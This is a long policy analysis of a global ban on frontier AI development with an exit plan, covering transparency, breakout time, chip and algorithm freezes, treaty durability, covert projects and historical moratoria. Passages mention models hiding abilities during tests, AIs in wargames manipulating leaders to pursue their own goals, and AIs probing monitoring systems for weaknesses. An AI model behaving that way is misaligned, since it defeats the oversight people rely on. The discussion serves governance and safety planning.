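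Publishing everything helps outsiders find mistakes in the project's safety research, but it also helps covert projects. A Plan A contributor has made rough estimates for three levels of openness. Under total transparency, nearly all algorithms and code are public. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a secure site, and auditors release redacted reports. Under strict secrecy, researchers and auditors stay inside the site, and the outside world gets only an occasional yes-or-no signal.

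| | Algorithms and data leaked | Model weights leaked | Total capability progress leaked | Safety-relevant information reaching outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Strict secrecy | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The estimates assume that half of progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. A covert project can gain the second half only by stealing the weights of a trained model, so:

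total leaked = ½ × (algorithms and data leaked) + ½ × (weights leaked)

For total transparency, this gives half of 67 plus half of 10, or about 38 per cent. The original table labels 67, 47 and 14 per cent as the fraction "defended", which must be a mistake, because if those were the fractions kept secret, the totals would be about 22, 27 and 43 per cent, and strict secrecy would leak the most. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives the same three figures as the fraction leaked.

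All these numbers are guesses by people who say they are not security experts. The guesses are also for a world where compute keeps growing. If a ban froze training compute, nearly all further progress would come from algorithms and data. The leaked share would then be closer to the 67, 47 and 14 per cent in the first column, but there would be much less progress to leak.

Strict secrecy is a poor fit for an exit plan because governments would have to lift the ban on the word of a few people whom no outsider could question. MAGIC's rules come close to this. Filtered transparency leaks 17 percentage points more than strict secrecy and releases 40 points more of the safety-relevant information. Total transparency leaks another 14 points and releases another 50 points of the safety-relevant information. Plan A favours total transparency because it treats badly informed regulators as a greater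 risk than covert projects.

Full research transparency would be politically difficult. The METR evaluator writing in Planned Obsolescence strongly favours it but notes that powerful companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects that the world will probably have to settle for outside auditors with less complete access. Readers of the AI Futures Project plan also objected that published techniques might make models that anyone can already download dangerously capable, and that publishing an algorithm is irreversible.

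How much the safety project should publish depends on the research. Most studies of existing models reveal little that would help a covert project, so the safety project should publish them by default and hold back only discoveries that make training much cheaper. If it trains stronger models, it should start with filtered reports and publish more as it learns what is safe to release. It should still give outside critics full access on site, since redacted reports are a weak basis for judging a safety case.

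### Who pays for safety work that everyone can copy

Openness also makes companies less willing to pay for safety research. Suppose a new alignment method would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $4 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $20 million, but no company would spend $10 million to gain $4 million if its rivals could use the method for free. Secrecy lets a company gain a commercial advantage, but it also prevents everybody else from using the method.

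One proposal is for governments to subsidise alignment research heavily. Plan A predicts that total transparency would cut AI companies' profits dramatically, so the subsidies would have to replace a good deal of private money. Governments could fund them with a levy on sales of AI services, so that companies that copied an alignment method would also have helped to pay for it.

Another proposal is a kind of temporary patent that would let a company that invents a safety technique deploy more capable models than its rivals. This would cost taxpayers less, but grants and cash prizes are safer, because the patent would reward safety work with permission to take more risk and give companies an incentive to exaggerate how well their techniques worked. Governments also could not offer this reward under a full halt.

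Companies would still leave some research undone. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* acknowledges that they might avoid looking for misbehaviour in their own models if they had to publish whatever they found. Subsidies to these companies would not remove that motive, so part of the subsidy money should go to outside teams with a right to test any company's models.

### What the charter should state

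The project's charter should settle its powers, resources and limits before work begins:

- who holds the most capable models, and which outsiders have a right to inspect, run and retrain them
- who can stop an experiment immediately, and how governments settle a dispute about it while it remains stopped
- a budget that lasts several years, with fixed shares of money and compute for independent teams
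- the most capable model the project may train, and a separate body that alone can raise that limit
- what the project publishes by default, who can withhold a result, and when that decision comes up for review
- a ban on using the project's models for commercial or military purposes
- regular public assessments of how hard alignment looks, with findings that would oblige the project to stop or change course
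- a full new review after every failed safety test, however many times the project has already had to wait

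## Choosing when the ban starts and what may grow during it

A safety project under a ban works mostly with the models that existed when the ban began. A later start gives researchers more capable models to learn from, but it leaves less room for mistakes because the world is closer to catastrophic AI. Waiting also gives companies time to buy more chips, and the stock of chips and algorithms can keep growing after the ban starts unless the ban's terms prevent it.

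### Waiting until a model is dangerous

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* discusses conditional pauses, a strategy that an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory argued for in 2023. Companies would keep training until standard tests showed that a model had reached a set level of danger. They would then have to stop, and could resume only with good evidence that the danger would not occur. One suggested trigger was a model that could do, with 80 per cent reliability, 80 per cent of the subtasks needed to copy itself and keep running without human help.

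A later pause would give safety researchers stronger models. The researcher also thought it might give them more time in total, because clearer evidence of danger should make governments willing to stop for longer. Companies wouldn't have to give up anything they were already doing, and most people can agree that nobody should build a system that looks very dangerous. A flat ban on anything above GPT-4 is easier to explain and harder to game, but the researcher considered these minor advantages.

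The same researcher thought the best outcome might be a permanent worldwide halt, with one closely monitored government project trying to build safe AI. That is close to a ban with an exit plan, and the researcher set it aside only because it seemed politically impossible.

Conditional pauses depend on tests of models that already exist. A model might hide an ability during a test, or the testers might fail to draw it out. Even if the test works, the dangerous model is by then on a company's servers, where a thief could copy it. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* argues for starting early because developers have little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI safe and will have very little time to work this out once it exists.

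### Pausing at the start of an intelligence explosion

Another proposal would pause development at the start of an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. The United States would promise in advance to halt frontier development for one month when a panel of experts declared that this period had begun. Other countries that verifiably did the same could send delegates to a convention, which would spend the month drafting treaties on AI and on other problems rapid progress would bring, such as new weapons and claims to resources in space.

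Politicians may find it easier to act on a declared starting point than on a gradual acceleration. The delegates would also have better AI to help them than negotiators have today. If the United States was more than a month ahead of its rivals, it would keep its lead.

A month is very little time to negotiate a treaty, since arms control talks between just two countries can take three or four years. Supporters of the proposal expect diplomats to draft most of the treaty beforehand. But if the explosion took only weeks, it could be well under way before the delegates met, and the pause would give spies an extra month to steal models. The plan makes more sense as a trigger for an already finished agreement.

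A different suggestion from 2023, which did not need a panel, was for countries to immediately pass laws that would, from 2025, ban any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed it. Governments would have had until then to create the body, and the ban would have taken effect even if they missed the deadline.

### Leaving enough time to catch a violator

A proposal from September 2026 sets the limit by asking how long it would take to catch someone who broke it. It borrows the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. For AI, breakout time is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted models and chips to catastrophic AI. The ban then has to satisfy this condition:

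breakout time > time to detect a violation + time to stop it

Suppose a dangerous system would take 10^26 FLOP to train. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, a secret group with 1,600 H100 chips would need about two years to train it. If inspectors needed 18 months to find the group and shut it down, they would stop the run about six months before it finished. But if someone published an algorithm that reduced the required compute by two-thirds, the run would take about eight months and finish long before inspectors could stop it.

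A ban that permits everything short of a dangerous model could therefore be too loose. Progress may also speed up as models improve, because people can use better models to build the next ones. A team might get from 80 to 100 per cent of the way to a dangerous model faster than it got from 60 to 80 per cent.

The proposal aims for a breakout time of at least two to three years. Nobody can estimate it accurately, so the three-year target is meant to ensure that the true figure is at least one. Danger here means AI that can improve itself without human help or help people carry out biological attacks. The proposal's author thinks self-improving AI could be only one or two years away at current rates, and would therefore destroy the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models. If someone leaked a better algorithm during the ban, the authorities could order companies to return to an older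 model.

Governments could also lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips. In one illustration, a ban that permits GPT-6 with a given number of chips leaves about as much time as a ban that permits only the weaker Claude Fable 5 with twice as many. For a ban with an exit plan, cutting chips is usually better than destroying the strongest models, because the safety project can learn the most from those models and most experiments on existing models need only a small share of the world's compute. If a model is too dangerous to leave with its developer, governments could move the only remaining copies to the project's secure site.

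Breakout time is a better basis for the starting date than a model's current behaviour, because it accounts for how quickly governments can react. Using it also gives governments a reason to register chips and train inspectors before the ban begins. If they can detect violations in three months instead of a year, the ban can safely start later or permit stronger models.

### Bostrom's calculation of the best time to launch

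Waiting also does harm, because people keep dying of diseases that superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. He asks which launch date would give people now alive the most years of life.

In his basic calculation, people face a yearly risk of death *m*₀ before the launch and a lower risk *m*₁ after a successful one. He sets *m*₀ at 1/40, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. He sets *m*₁ at 1/1,400, roughly the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, because he assumes that superintelligence would defeat ageing. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. The probability of failure starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed fraction *g* each year as safety research advances. If *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the best time to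 launch is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the amount in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the amount is about 1.07 and the best delay is eight months.

The formula also gives the risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile, (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). This level doesn't depend on the initial risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the waiting times below, and the last column follows from the formula.

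| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never | 97% |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years | 69% |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years | 3% |
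| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1% |

Long delays make sense here only if the initial risk is very high and safety research advances slowly. Fast progress would soon make the risk low enough to end the delay, and with almost no progress, most people now alive would die waiting.

The last column is alarming, because someone who followed the formula would accept a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone if safety research reduced the risk by a tenth each year. The formula accepts so much risk mainly because it assumes that success brings 1,400 more years of life. If success brought only 60, the best delay from an initial risk of 20 per cent would be almost 11 years instead of eight months.

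The calculation also treats a year of life in the distant future as equal to a year now. If people instead value each later year 3 per cent less than the one before, and the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. Bostrom also finds that people should launch sooner if life after a successful launch would be twice as good, and wait somewhat longer if they gain less from each extra year of an already long life.

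The biggest omission is future generations, since the calculation counts only people now alive. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that this standpoint is correct or that he endorses it overall. In a separate exchange about the paper, a critic said the standpoint obviously shouldn't be the basis of society's decisions, and Bostrom answered that governments usually take an even narrower view, because they care little about people in the distant future or in other countries. Even if he is right about governments, that doesn't justify their priorities. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

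*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of launching AGI with the danger that something else destroys humanity first. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year removes more risk from the launch than it adds from other catastrophes. Suppose those other catastrophes have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and the risk from AI again starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth annually. Someone who only wanted humanity to survive would wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI was below 1 per cent. The facts about AI are the same as in Bostrom's eight-month case, so the difference comes from the values assumed in each calculation.

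Bostrom also considers a more realistic version with two stages. In the first, developers don't yet have AGI, so safety researchers study weaker systems. In the second, AGI exists but its developers have not fully deployed it. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" in the second stage, because researchers can finally test the real system and use it as an assistant. Safety improves very quickly for weeks or months and fairly quickly for about another year, then more slowly as researchers run out of easier problems. In many of his scenarios the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

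The windfall is plausible, but Bostrom assumes it without measurements to support it, and his advice to pause late depends largely on that assumption. During the pause, somebody would also have to guard a system capable of causing a catastrophe while competitors tried to build their own. A leading company could pause without a treaty for as long as its lead lasted, and *Pause For Thought* notes that OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind have promised something like this. But Bostrom estimates that the current leader, whoever it is, is only a few months ahead. A longer pause would need an agreement that governments had prepared in advance.

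He also warns that pausing too early could look pointless and make people less willing to accept a pause later. That is a reason to explain what the early years are for. A government that uses them to register chips, train inspectors and begin long experiments can point to results even if no dangerous model appears.

### What happens when the limits come off

The best-known objection to a pause is that computing hardware would keep improving while it lasts. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that most proposals would stop companies from training stronger models but leave chipmakers free to improve their products. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. If governments then lifted the pause all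 at once, developers could immediately train far more capable models, and researchers would have little time to find and correct faults in one system before the next arrived.

This backlog is called an overhang. Researchers can also create one in algorithms if they keep developing methods that nobody is allowed to use in a large training run.

David Manheim, who argued for a moratorium in the same debate, replied that serious proposals don't lift every limit at once. He wanted international rules that officials could relax for one type of system at a time, as experts became confident it was safe. Belrose had already considered a gradual ending and thought it would only partly help, because the compute that companies could legally use would still grow faster than normal while they caught up.

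This is correct, but a slow release is very different from a jump. If governments spread the end of a ten-year pause over another ten years, legal compute would have to grow 256-fold in that time to use up the backlog and keep pace with new chips. That is about 74 per cent a year, compared with the usual 32 per cent. Regulators could also raise the limit at the usual rate and never release the backlog. Resisting pressure from companies to go faster would be harder, and Belrose expected a bitter political fight over the timing that had little to do with safety.

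A reader of *AI pause will likely backfire* proposed a high limit on training compute that starts around 10^26 FLOP and doubles every year. Developers would keep making some progress, so they would have less of a backlog to release. Belrose agreed that overhang is less acute in a slowdown than in a full moratorium. But a high limit leaves little safety margin if dangerous AI takes less compute than expected. Another reader pointed out that a company could get around the limit by training a hundred specialised models just below it and connecting them into one system. Limiting how many such runs each company may do would make this harder.

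Manheim's reply works for a ban that governments end deliberately, but if the agreement collapses, nobody is left to release the backlog slowly. Drafters have to consider how much the world could build with the chips and algorithms that exist on the day the ban fails.

### How extra chips could speed up a race

Plan A lets the chip supply grow and holds back algorithmic progress instead, because inspectors can guard chips more easily than algorithms. Forethought calculates that total compute in the scenario would be about 100 times larger by 2033, three years after the deal, and about 10,000 times larger by 2040.

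The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so increasing compute by a factor of *C* would make it about 5^(log₁₀ *C*) times faster. The last column below assumes that the explosion would have taken a year with 2030 chips.

| Growth in compute | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 times | About ten weeks |
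| 100 times (2033) | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 1,000 times | 125 times | About three days |
| 10,000 times (2040) | About 600 times | About 14 hours |

The last row is a long extrapolation from a rough estimate, and an explosion lasting less than a day may be impossible, because more chips can't speed up sequential experiments indefinitely. But even two weeks would be too short for most governments to understand what was happening and agree on a response.

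Banned algorithms would make the problem worse. In Plan A, an international consortium decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could start using all the banned algorithms at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips for an explosion of their own, so each would have more rivals to fear. Forethought worries that a government might break the deal simply because it expected someone else to break it first.

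How much the growth of compute matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. If an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't add much risk. But if the risk is 10 per cent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, building 10,000 times more compute could create a new danger. One contributor to Plan A accepts that unmanaged growth in chips could leave the world worse off than no slowdown.

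The figures suggest that compute can grow only about 36-fold if governments want an explosion to take at least a month, so that they have time to react. At Plan A's initial pace, compute would pass that level in a little over two years.

### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. American chips would stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted "continue" message from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. If either country detected a violation, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

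The locations are meant to make the data centres impossible to defend. A government leaving the deal would be expected to wreck its own data centres so that its rival could not capture them. Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips in "cold storage", in proportions close to the balance before the deal, so in principle both would return to roughly where they started.

Forethought doubts that this would work, for three reasons. Inspectors might detect a violation too late, because a delay of a few days would use up much of the time available if an explosion took two weeks. The violator could smuggle out its best model before it lost the data centres. It might also have millions of expert-level AIs searching for weaknesses in the monitoring system. Forethought suggests that AIs everywhere should refuse to help with such searches, although people who want to strengthen the system need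 to study the same weaknesses.

Destroying the chips might also take too long. A violator could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, disrupt its rival's armed forces and fly in troops to defend the data centres. A ban on military forces near the sites would help. A third power would make the arrangement much harder. If Europe caught up, it might have to place some of its data centres near the United States and others near China. Neither country could then destroy all of Europe's chips alone, and China and Europe could break the deal together.

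Forethought's greatest concern is that governments would not carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that deters a country from launching a nuclear attack would here deter it from punishing a violation, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. The punishing country would also have to destroy chip factories and the new industry that AI had built, or the violator could soon replace its losses. In Plan A's later years, that would mean wrecking much of the world economy over a danger that some leaders might no longer believe in.

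China would have an extra reason to hesitate, because carrying out the threat would take it from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. In the scenario, China has about 20 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35 per cent. In cold storage, China has 8 per cent and the United States has 80 per cent.

As a remedy, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy both countries' industries. It would also require governments to trust AI with weapons while they were still trying to find out whether it was trustworthy.

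The objections are weaker early in the deal. While there are few chips, an intelligence explosion would take longer and governments would lose less by destroying data centres. The threat to destroy them becomes harder to carry out as chips accumulate, which is when the world would depend on it most.

### Freezing hardware or software

The alternative is to stop building chips and let algorithms advance slowly. If the ban collapsed, the race that followed would be slower, since every country would still have roughly the compute it started with. Governments could also pause again more easily if something went wrong.

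This option has two serious disadvantages. Without new chips, developers would have less compute to make up for the performance they lose by keeping AI reasoning readable. Algorithms also leak, so Forethought suggests tightening security and favoring algorithms that work only on very large clusters. Developers could also design software and chips so closely around each other that stolen software would run badly on other chips.

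| What may grow | What the safety project gains | If the ban collapses | Changing course later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, while algorithms stay restricted | Larger models with readable reasoning | The race resumes with far more compute | Someone has to destroy or lock away valuable chips and factories |
| Algorithms, while the number of chips stays fixed | Stronger models that may be harder to understand | The race resumes with better methods on the old chips | Governments can add chips but can't recall leaked algorithms |
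| Neither | More time with existing models | The race resumes close to where it stopped | Governments can later release either |
| Both, under a fixed cap on training | Cheaper and better experiments below the cap | The race resumes with a backlog of both | Governments would have to reverse progress in both |

Forethought is unsure which of the first two is safer but would start with software, because that choice is easier to reverse. If researchers found that they couldn't align models with unreadable reasoning, governments could allow more chips, although building them would take time. Starting with chips would be harder to reverse, because their owners would resist giving them up.

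The argument about owners is convincing, but software advances can be reversed only while they stay secret. If the project published its methods or spies stole them, a later freeze on software would achieve little, because a government can't make people forget an algorithm the way it can switch off a chip.

Freezing both at first is therefore the most reversible choice, although the project would lose some help from stronger AI. The ban would need to limit chip production as well as restrict better designs, though factories could still replace failed chips. Governments could later allow more compute in small steps, but only when inspectors had shown in exercises that they could find and stop a violation within the breakout time that the extra chips would leave.

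## Keeping the ban in force until its purpose is met

Freezing chips and algorithms gains time only while governments enforce the freeze. They may abandon a ban, or stop enforcing it, before anyone knows how to build advanced AI safely. They may also keep it long after the safety project has succeeded, because nobody has a strong enough reason to end it. Guarding against one failure can make the other more likely, since a treaty that is hard to leave is usually also hard to relax.

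### How long an agreement might last

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks there is a 35 to 40 per cent chance that within five years an international slowdown deal will either dissolve or stay in force on paper but lose much of its effect. He considers the two outcomes about equally likely. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, puts the project's own estimate for ten years at roughly 48 per cent.

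These judgements are very uncertain because countries have never tried a deal like this, but together they imply that most of the danger comes early. An agreement that survived its first five years would have a 13 to 20 per cent chance of declining in the next five. If the risk then stayed at that lower level, the agreement would have a 27 to 34 per cent chance of lasting the 25 years that Soares's slowest work needs, compared with about 18 per cent if the risk were constant throughout.

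The record of arms control gives some reason for both pessimism and optimism. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight and that verified compliance has declined for thirty years. Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms control treaties in the past two decades. Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Arms Control* (2025) notes that most past arrangements were legally binding treaties between two countries. Some lasted a long time. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, was in force from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002. Thirty years would be a great success for an AI ban with a working safety project, though the potential profits from AI are larger than those from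 missile defences ever were.

Friedman doubts that better inspections would solve the problem. Inspectors can find out whether a country has broken a rule, but they can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as its leaders and its relative power change. Plan A would attract China by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would find hardest to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead would look like containment to Beijing. An article in War on the Rocks likewise warns that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

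A shared danger was not enough to produce an early deal on nuclear weapons. In 1946, the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under an international authority. The Soviet Union had as much to fear from nuclear war as anyone, but it rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

A discovery could also suddenly change the incentives. Some people want American and Chinese officials to work permanently in each other's laboratories and keep new algorithms secret from everyone else. In a discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project, a critic asked what would happen if such a laboratory found a way to run superintelligence on very few chips. Both governments would know the method, and either could use it undetected. The deal would then hold only if each government feared misaligned AI enough not to run the system, even while suspecting that its rival might. The person proposing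 the secrecy conceded that human extinction would probably follow within three years, and valued the secrecy only for the delay it would provide before such a discovery. This is another reason for a ban to slow research on algorithms as well as restrict chips, since inspecting data centres can't protect a deal after such a discovery.

Friedman would build up to a large agreement, starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that governments can reverse. He also recommends withdrawal periods and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader. The missile treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. An AI treaty could require longer and keep inspectors at the data centres until the notice period ended, so that a government could not announce that it was leaving and start a large training run the next day.

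### What a covert project could achieve

A government could also stay in the agreement and cheat. Most chips would be easy for inspectors to find because they sit in data centres the size of small cities. As Astral Codex Ten explains, governments could trace most of the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC. Plan A aims for declarations that cover about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute, but Friedman points out that, by the project's own assessment, many of the systems needed to verify them do not exist yet.

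A member of Kokotajlo's team gives a median guess that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. The team thinks an American project could probably divert a similar share. In the branch of the scenario where China tries it, the covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips in 2029. The world has 200 million by then and uses half of them for AI research, so the project has about one chip for every 200 used openly for that research. The project's chips may also wear out after about five years, and buying replacements would give inspectors another chance to find it.

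A Plan A contributor puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal at around 20 per cent. This includes cases in which the project doesn't finish but gets far enough to force the other governments to abandon their schedule. The scenario itself puts a covert project's chance of victory below 10 per cent in the circumstances it describes, and concludes that the attempt isn't worthwhile. A government might cheat as insurance against the other side's cheating. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might sign the deal and cheat anyway, because slowing the United States would be a gain even if the secret project failed. That reason is weaker, because China would get the same gain by complying, and a discovered project could end the slowdown.

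A small secret project that escapes detection gains a larger advantage under a full halt than it would if AI advanced openly, as in Plan A. Under Plan A, a project with 100,000 chips may remain far behind what everyone else can use. If governments have dismantled the chip industry and forbidden stronger models, the same project could produce the most capable AI in the world.

More chips also make inspection harder. To be sure that nobody has 500,000 hidden chips, inspectors have to account for 99.75 per cent of a stock of 200 million. With a hundred times as many chips, they would have to account for 99.9975 per cent, so small errors in the records would matter much more. The task would not become a hundred times harder, though, because inspectors could track new chips from the factory.

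Even a covert project that builds a superintelligence might not win immediately. If the system needed factories, robots and power stations to act on its plans, other countries could see them being built. But nobody knows whether it would need them, and watching for construction would not protect other countries if the system could cause a catastrophe with equipment the project already had.

The contributor who gave the 20 per cent figure considers open breakdown a greater and more neglected danger than covert projects. Better inspections still help with both. A government that suspects a secret project and doubts the project can be stopped may leave the agreement and join the race, even if no such project exists.

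### What the wargames suggest

The AI Futures Project also runs tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. One person who took part in two of these described how they ended. In one, a competent American president who was frightened of AI led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was competent and frightened of AI, but the leading American companies behaved as the players expected them to in real life. China failed to get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

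When the United States proposed the pause, even China's economic partners, such as Brazil, were too afraid of opposing the Americans to support China's counterproposal. In the exercise where China wanted the pause, it had little to offer an American company that was ahead and didn't fear losing control. That exercise began only about nine months before superintelligence, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly. Two games with invented leaders are not enough to estimate a probability, and they tested how a deal starts more than how it lasts. But they suggest a ban would be at serious risk if a later American president stopped believing in it.

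In the game in which China failed, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's compute. This made Taiwan far more important, because a month of its chip production was now a larger share of the compute that remained. The AIs in that game also came to advise every important leader and used quarrels between people to advance their own goals. A slowdown that permits very persuasive AI could lose its political support this way, even if inspectors found no violations.

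### Why early results matter

Lifland prefers Plan A to a full halt mainly because he thinks a deal may not last. A safety project that takes ten years to produce anything usable has about an even chance of losing the deal first. At his five-year rate, a project that needs three years has about a 75 per cent chance of producing something before the deal declines. He therefore wants researchers to use better AI as soon as they safely can. He also guesses that a full halt would be more likely to break down than Plan A, because stronger AI could help people find ways to stabilise the agreement, though he admits that it could also destabilise it in other ways.

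Supporters of a full halt agree that the ban could break down and that this is a serious danger, but they think moving closer to dangerous capability makes the danger worse. A rule against training any new model gives everyone an obvious place to stop. Once governments have allowed several stronger models, every new limit is a matter of degree, and each country can argue for moving it slightly. A country that leaves also starts closer to superintelligence, which makes leaving more tempting.

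The reply is persuasive about the stability of the agreement, but Lifland's point about timing also applies to a full halt. During a halt, researchers can still start with work that would be useful if the race resumed next year, such as tests for hidden goals in existing models or security measures that any company could adopt. They can publish each method when it is ready, with instructions and code, instead of saving everything for a final report. Theoretical work that takes 25 years should also start on the first day, but it should not take the whole budget.

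### Research that goes abroad or underground

Critics of bans often argue that research will move to wherever it remains legal. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI (not the Peter Barnett who helped write MIRI's draft), compares this problem to tax havens. Nearly all governments would benefit from cooperating to keep taxes on capital high, but havens survive because each one profits from undercutting the rest. Barnett thinks a country that developed advanced AI alone could become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade, so it would have an even stronger reason to break away than a tax haven does.

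Most industries have not moved so easily. Inventors cluster in a few places with skilled workers, investors and reliable laws, and when regulation ruins one cluster, work in that field often slows everywhere. American rules on nuclear power appear to have held back reactor research in other countries too. Copying a finished technology is much easier than inventing it, so it is easier for a ban to prevent superintelligence than to stop its spread once it exists.

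AI researchers can move more easily than reactor engineers. They can work remotely, and they can send a finished model abroad as a file. But large training runs still need advanced chips, and only a few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them. A country that welcomed researchers whose work was banned elsewhere would also need the chips, at least until algorithms became much more efficient.

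Secret state programmes are harder to prevent than the migration of individuals. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. An AI ban without inspectors could fail in the same way, putting law-abiding researchers out of work while a government's secret laboratory carried on.

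Countries outside the agreement would also be tempted to recruit unemployed specialists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Japan and European countries funded the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A safety project could similarly employ AI researchers. Employing 5,000 of them at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $2.5 billion a year and give the project people who understand how frontier models work.

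### How a temporary ban could become permanent

In the same essay, Barnett warns that a pause on AI might never end. He gives a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would restrict advanced AI for at least ten years longer than if governments had left it alone, with no predictable end date. He says legislators could cause this by passing an indefinite ban, repeatedly extending a temporary one, or regulating AI so strictly that nobody could afford to build it.

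In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its oldest nuclear plants. The moratorium became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power, and the last German reactors closed in 2023. In the United States, nuclear power remained legal, but regulators kept adding requirements. No reactor ordered after 1978 entered service until 2023.

Barnett expects governments to extend an AI pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a model isn't hiding its intentions. He doubts that companies required to prove this could do so even within decades. The longer the pause lasted, the more officials would fear a sudden jump in capability when it ended. People who wanted to keep their jobs or disliked AI would support the pause for reasons unrelated to safety.

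He also argues that enforcement would become oppressive because, as chips and algorithms improve, small groups could eventually afford to train dangerous AI. He estimates that even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, normal hardware progress could cancel the increase in about a decade. Stopping small groups would then require monitoring researchers and restricting what they publish. He concludes, with some uncertainty, that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state, and that the distrust it created could outlast the ban. He would accept even a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he thought the evidence was too weak.

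Defenders of a long pause reply that it would probably require neither a world government nor an end to economic growth. Governments have held back nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and human genetic modification without either. They also dispute Barnett's assumption that progress would continue at its usual rate. If investors and talented researchers left the field, algorithms would improve more slowly, and police would have less to find.

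For a ban of about fifty years, the defenders have the better argument, because most of their examples have lasted roughly that long. They have much less evidence for a ban of several centuries, and a breakthrough that let anyone train superintelligence at home would make the police state Barnett fears much more likely. Their reply also makes his other worry more serious, because if a ban can last for decades without much cost or oppression, most people will barely notice it, and politicians will have little reason to reconsider it after the safety project has succeeded.

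### What ended earlier moratoria

Barnett divides past moratoria into those that governments or scientists quickly lifted and those that became indefinite. Someone designing an exit plan can learn more from why each one ended and what research it allowed while in force than from this division.

| Moratorium | What ended it | What research contributed while it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Safety rules from the US National Institutes of Health | Weakened bacteria and a scheme for containing experiments |
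| H5N1 transmission studies, 2012–13 | A decision by the researchers who had started it | Little direct evidence about the risk of the paused experiments |
| US funding for gain-of-function studies, 2014–17 | A new federal process for reviewing proposals | A commissioned risk assessment, plus some exempted projects |
| US funding for dangerous gain-of-function studies, from 2025 | A new policy was meant to end it within months | No research programme tied to the ending |
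| Nuclear testing, 1958–61 | The Soviet Union resumed testing | Better methods of detecting tests |
| Human germline editing, since 2015 | Nothing so far | Laboratory studies that revealed further dangers |

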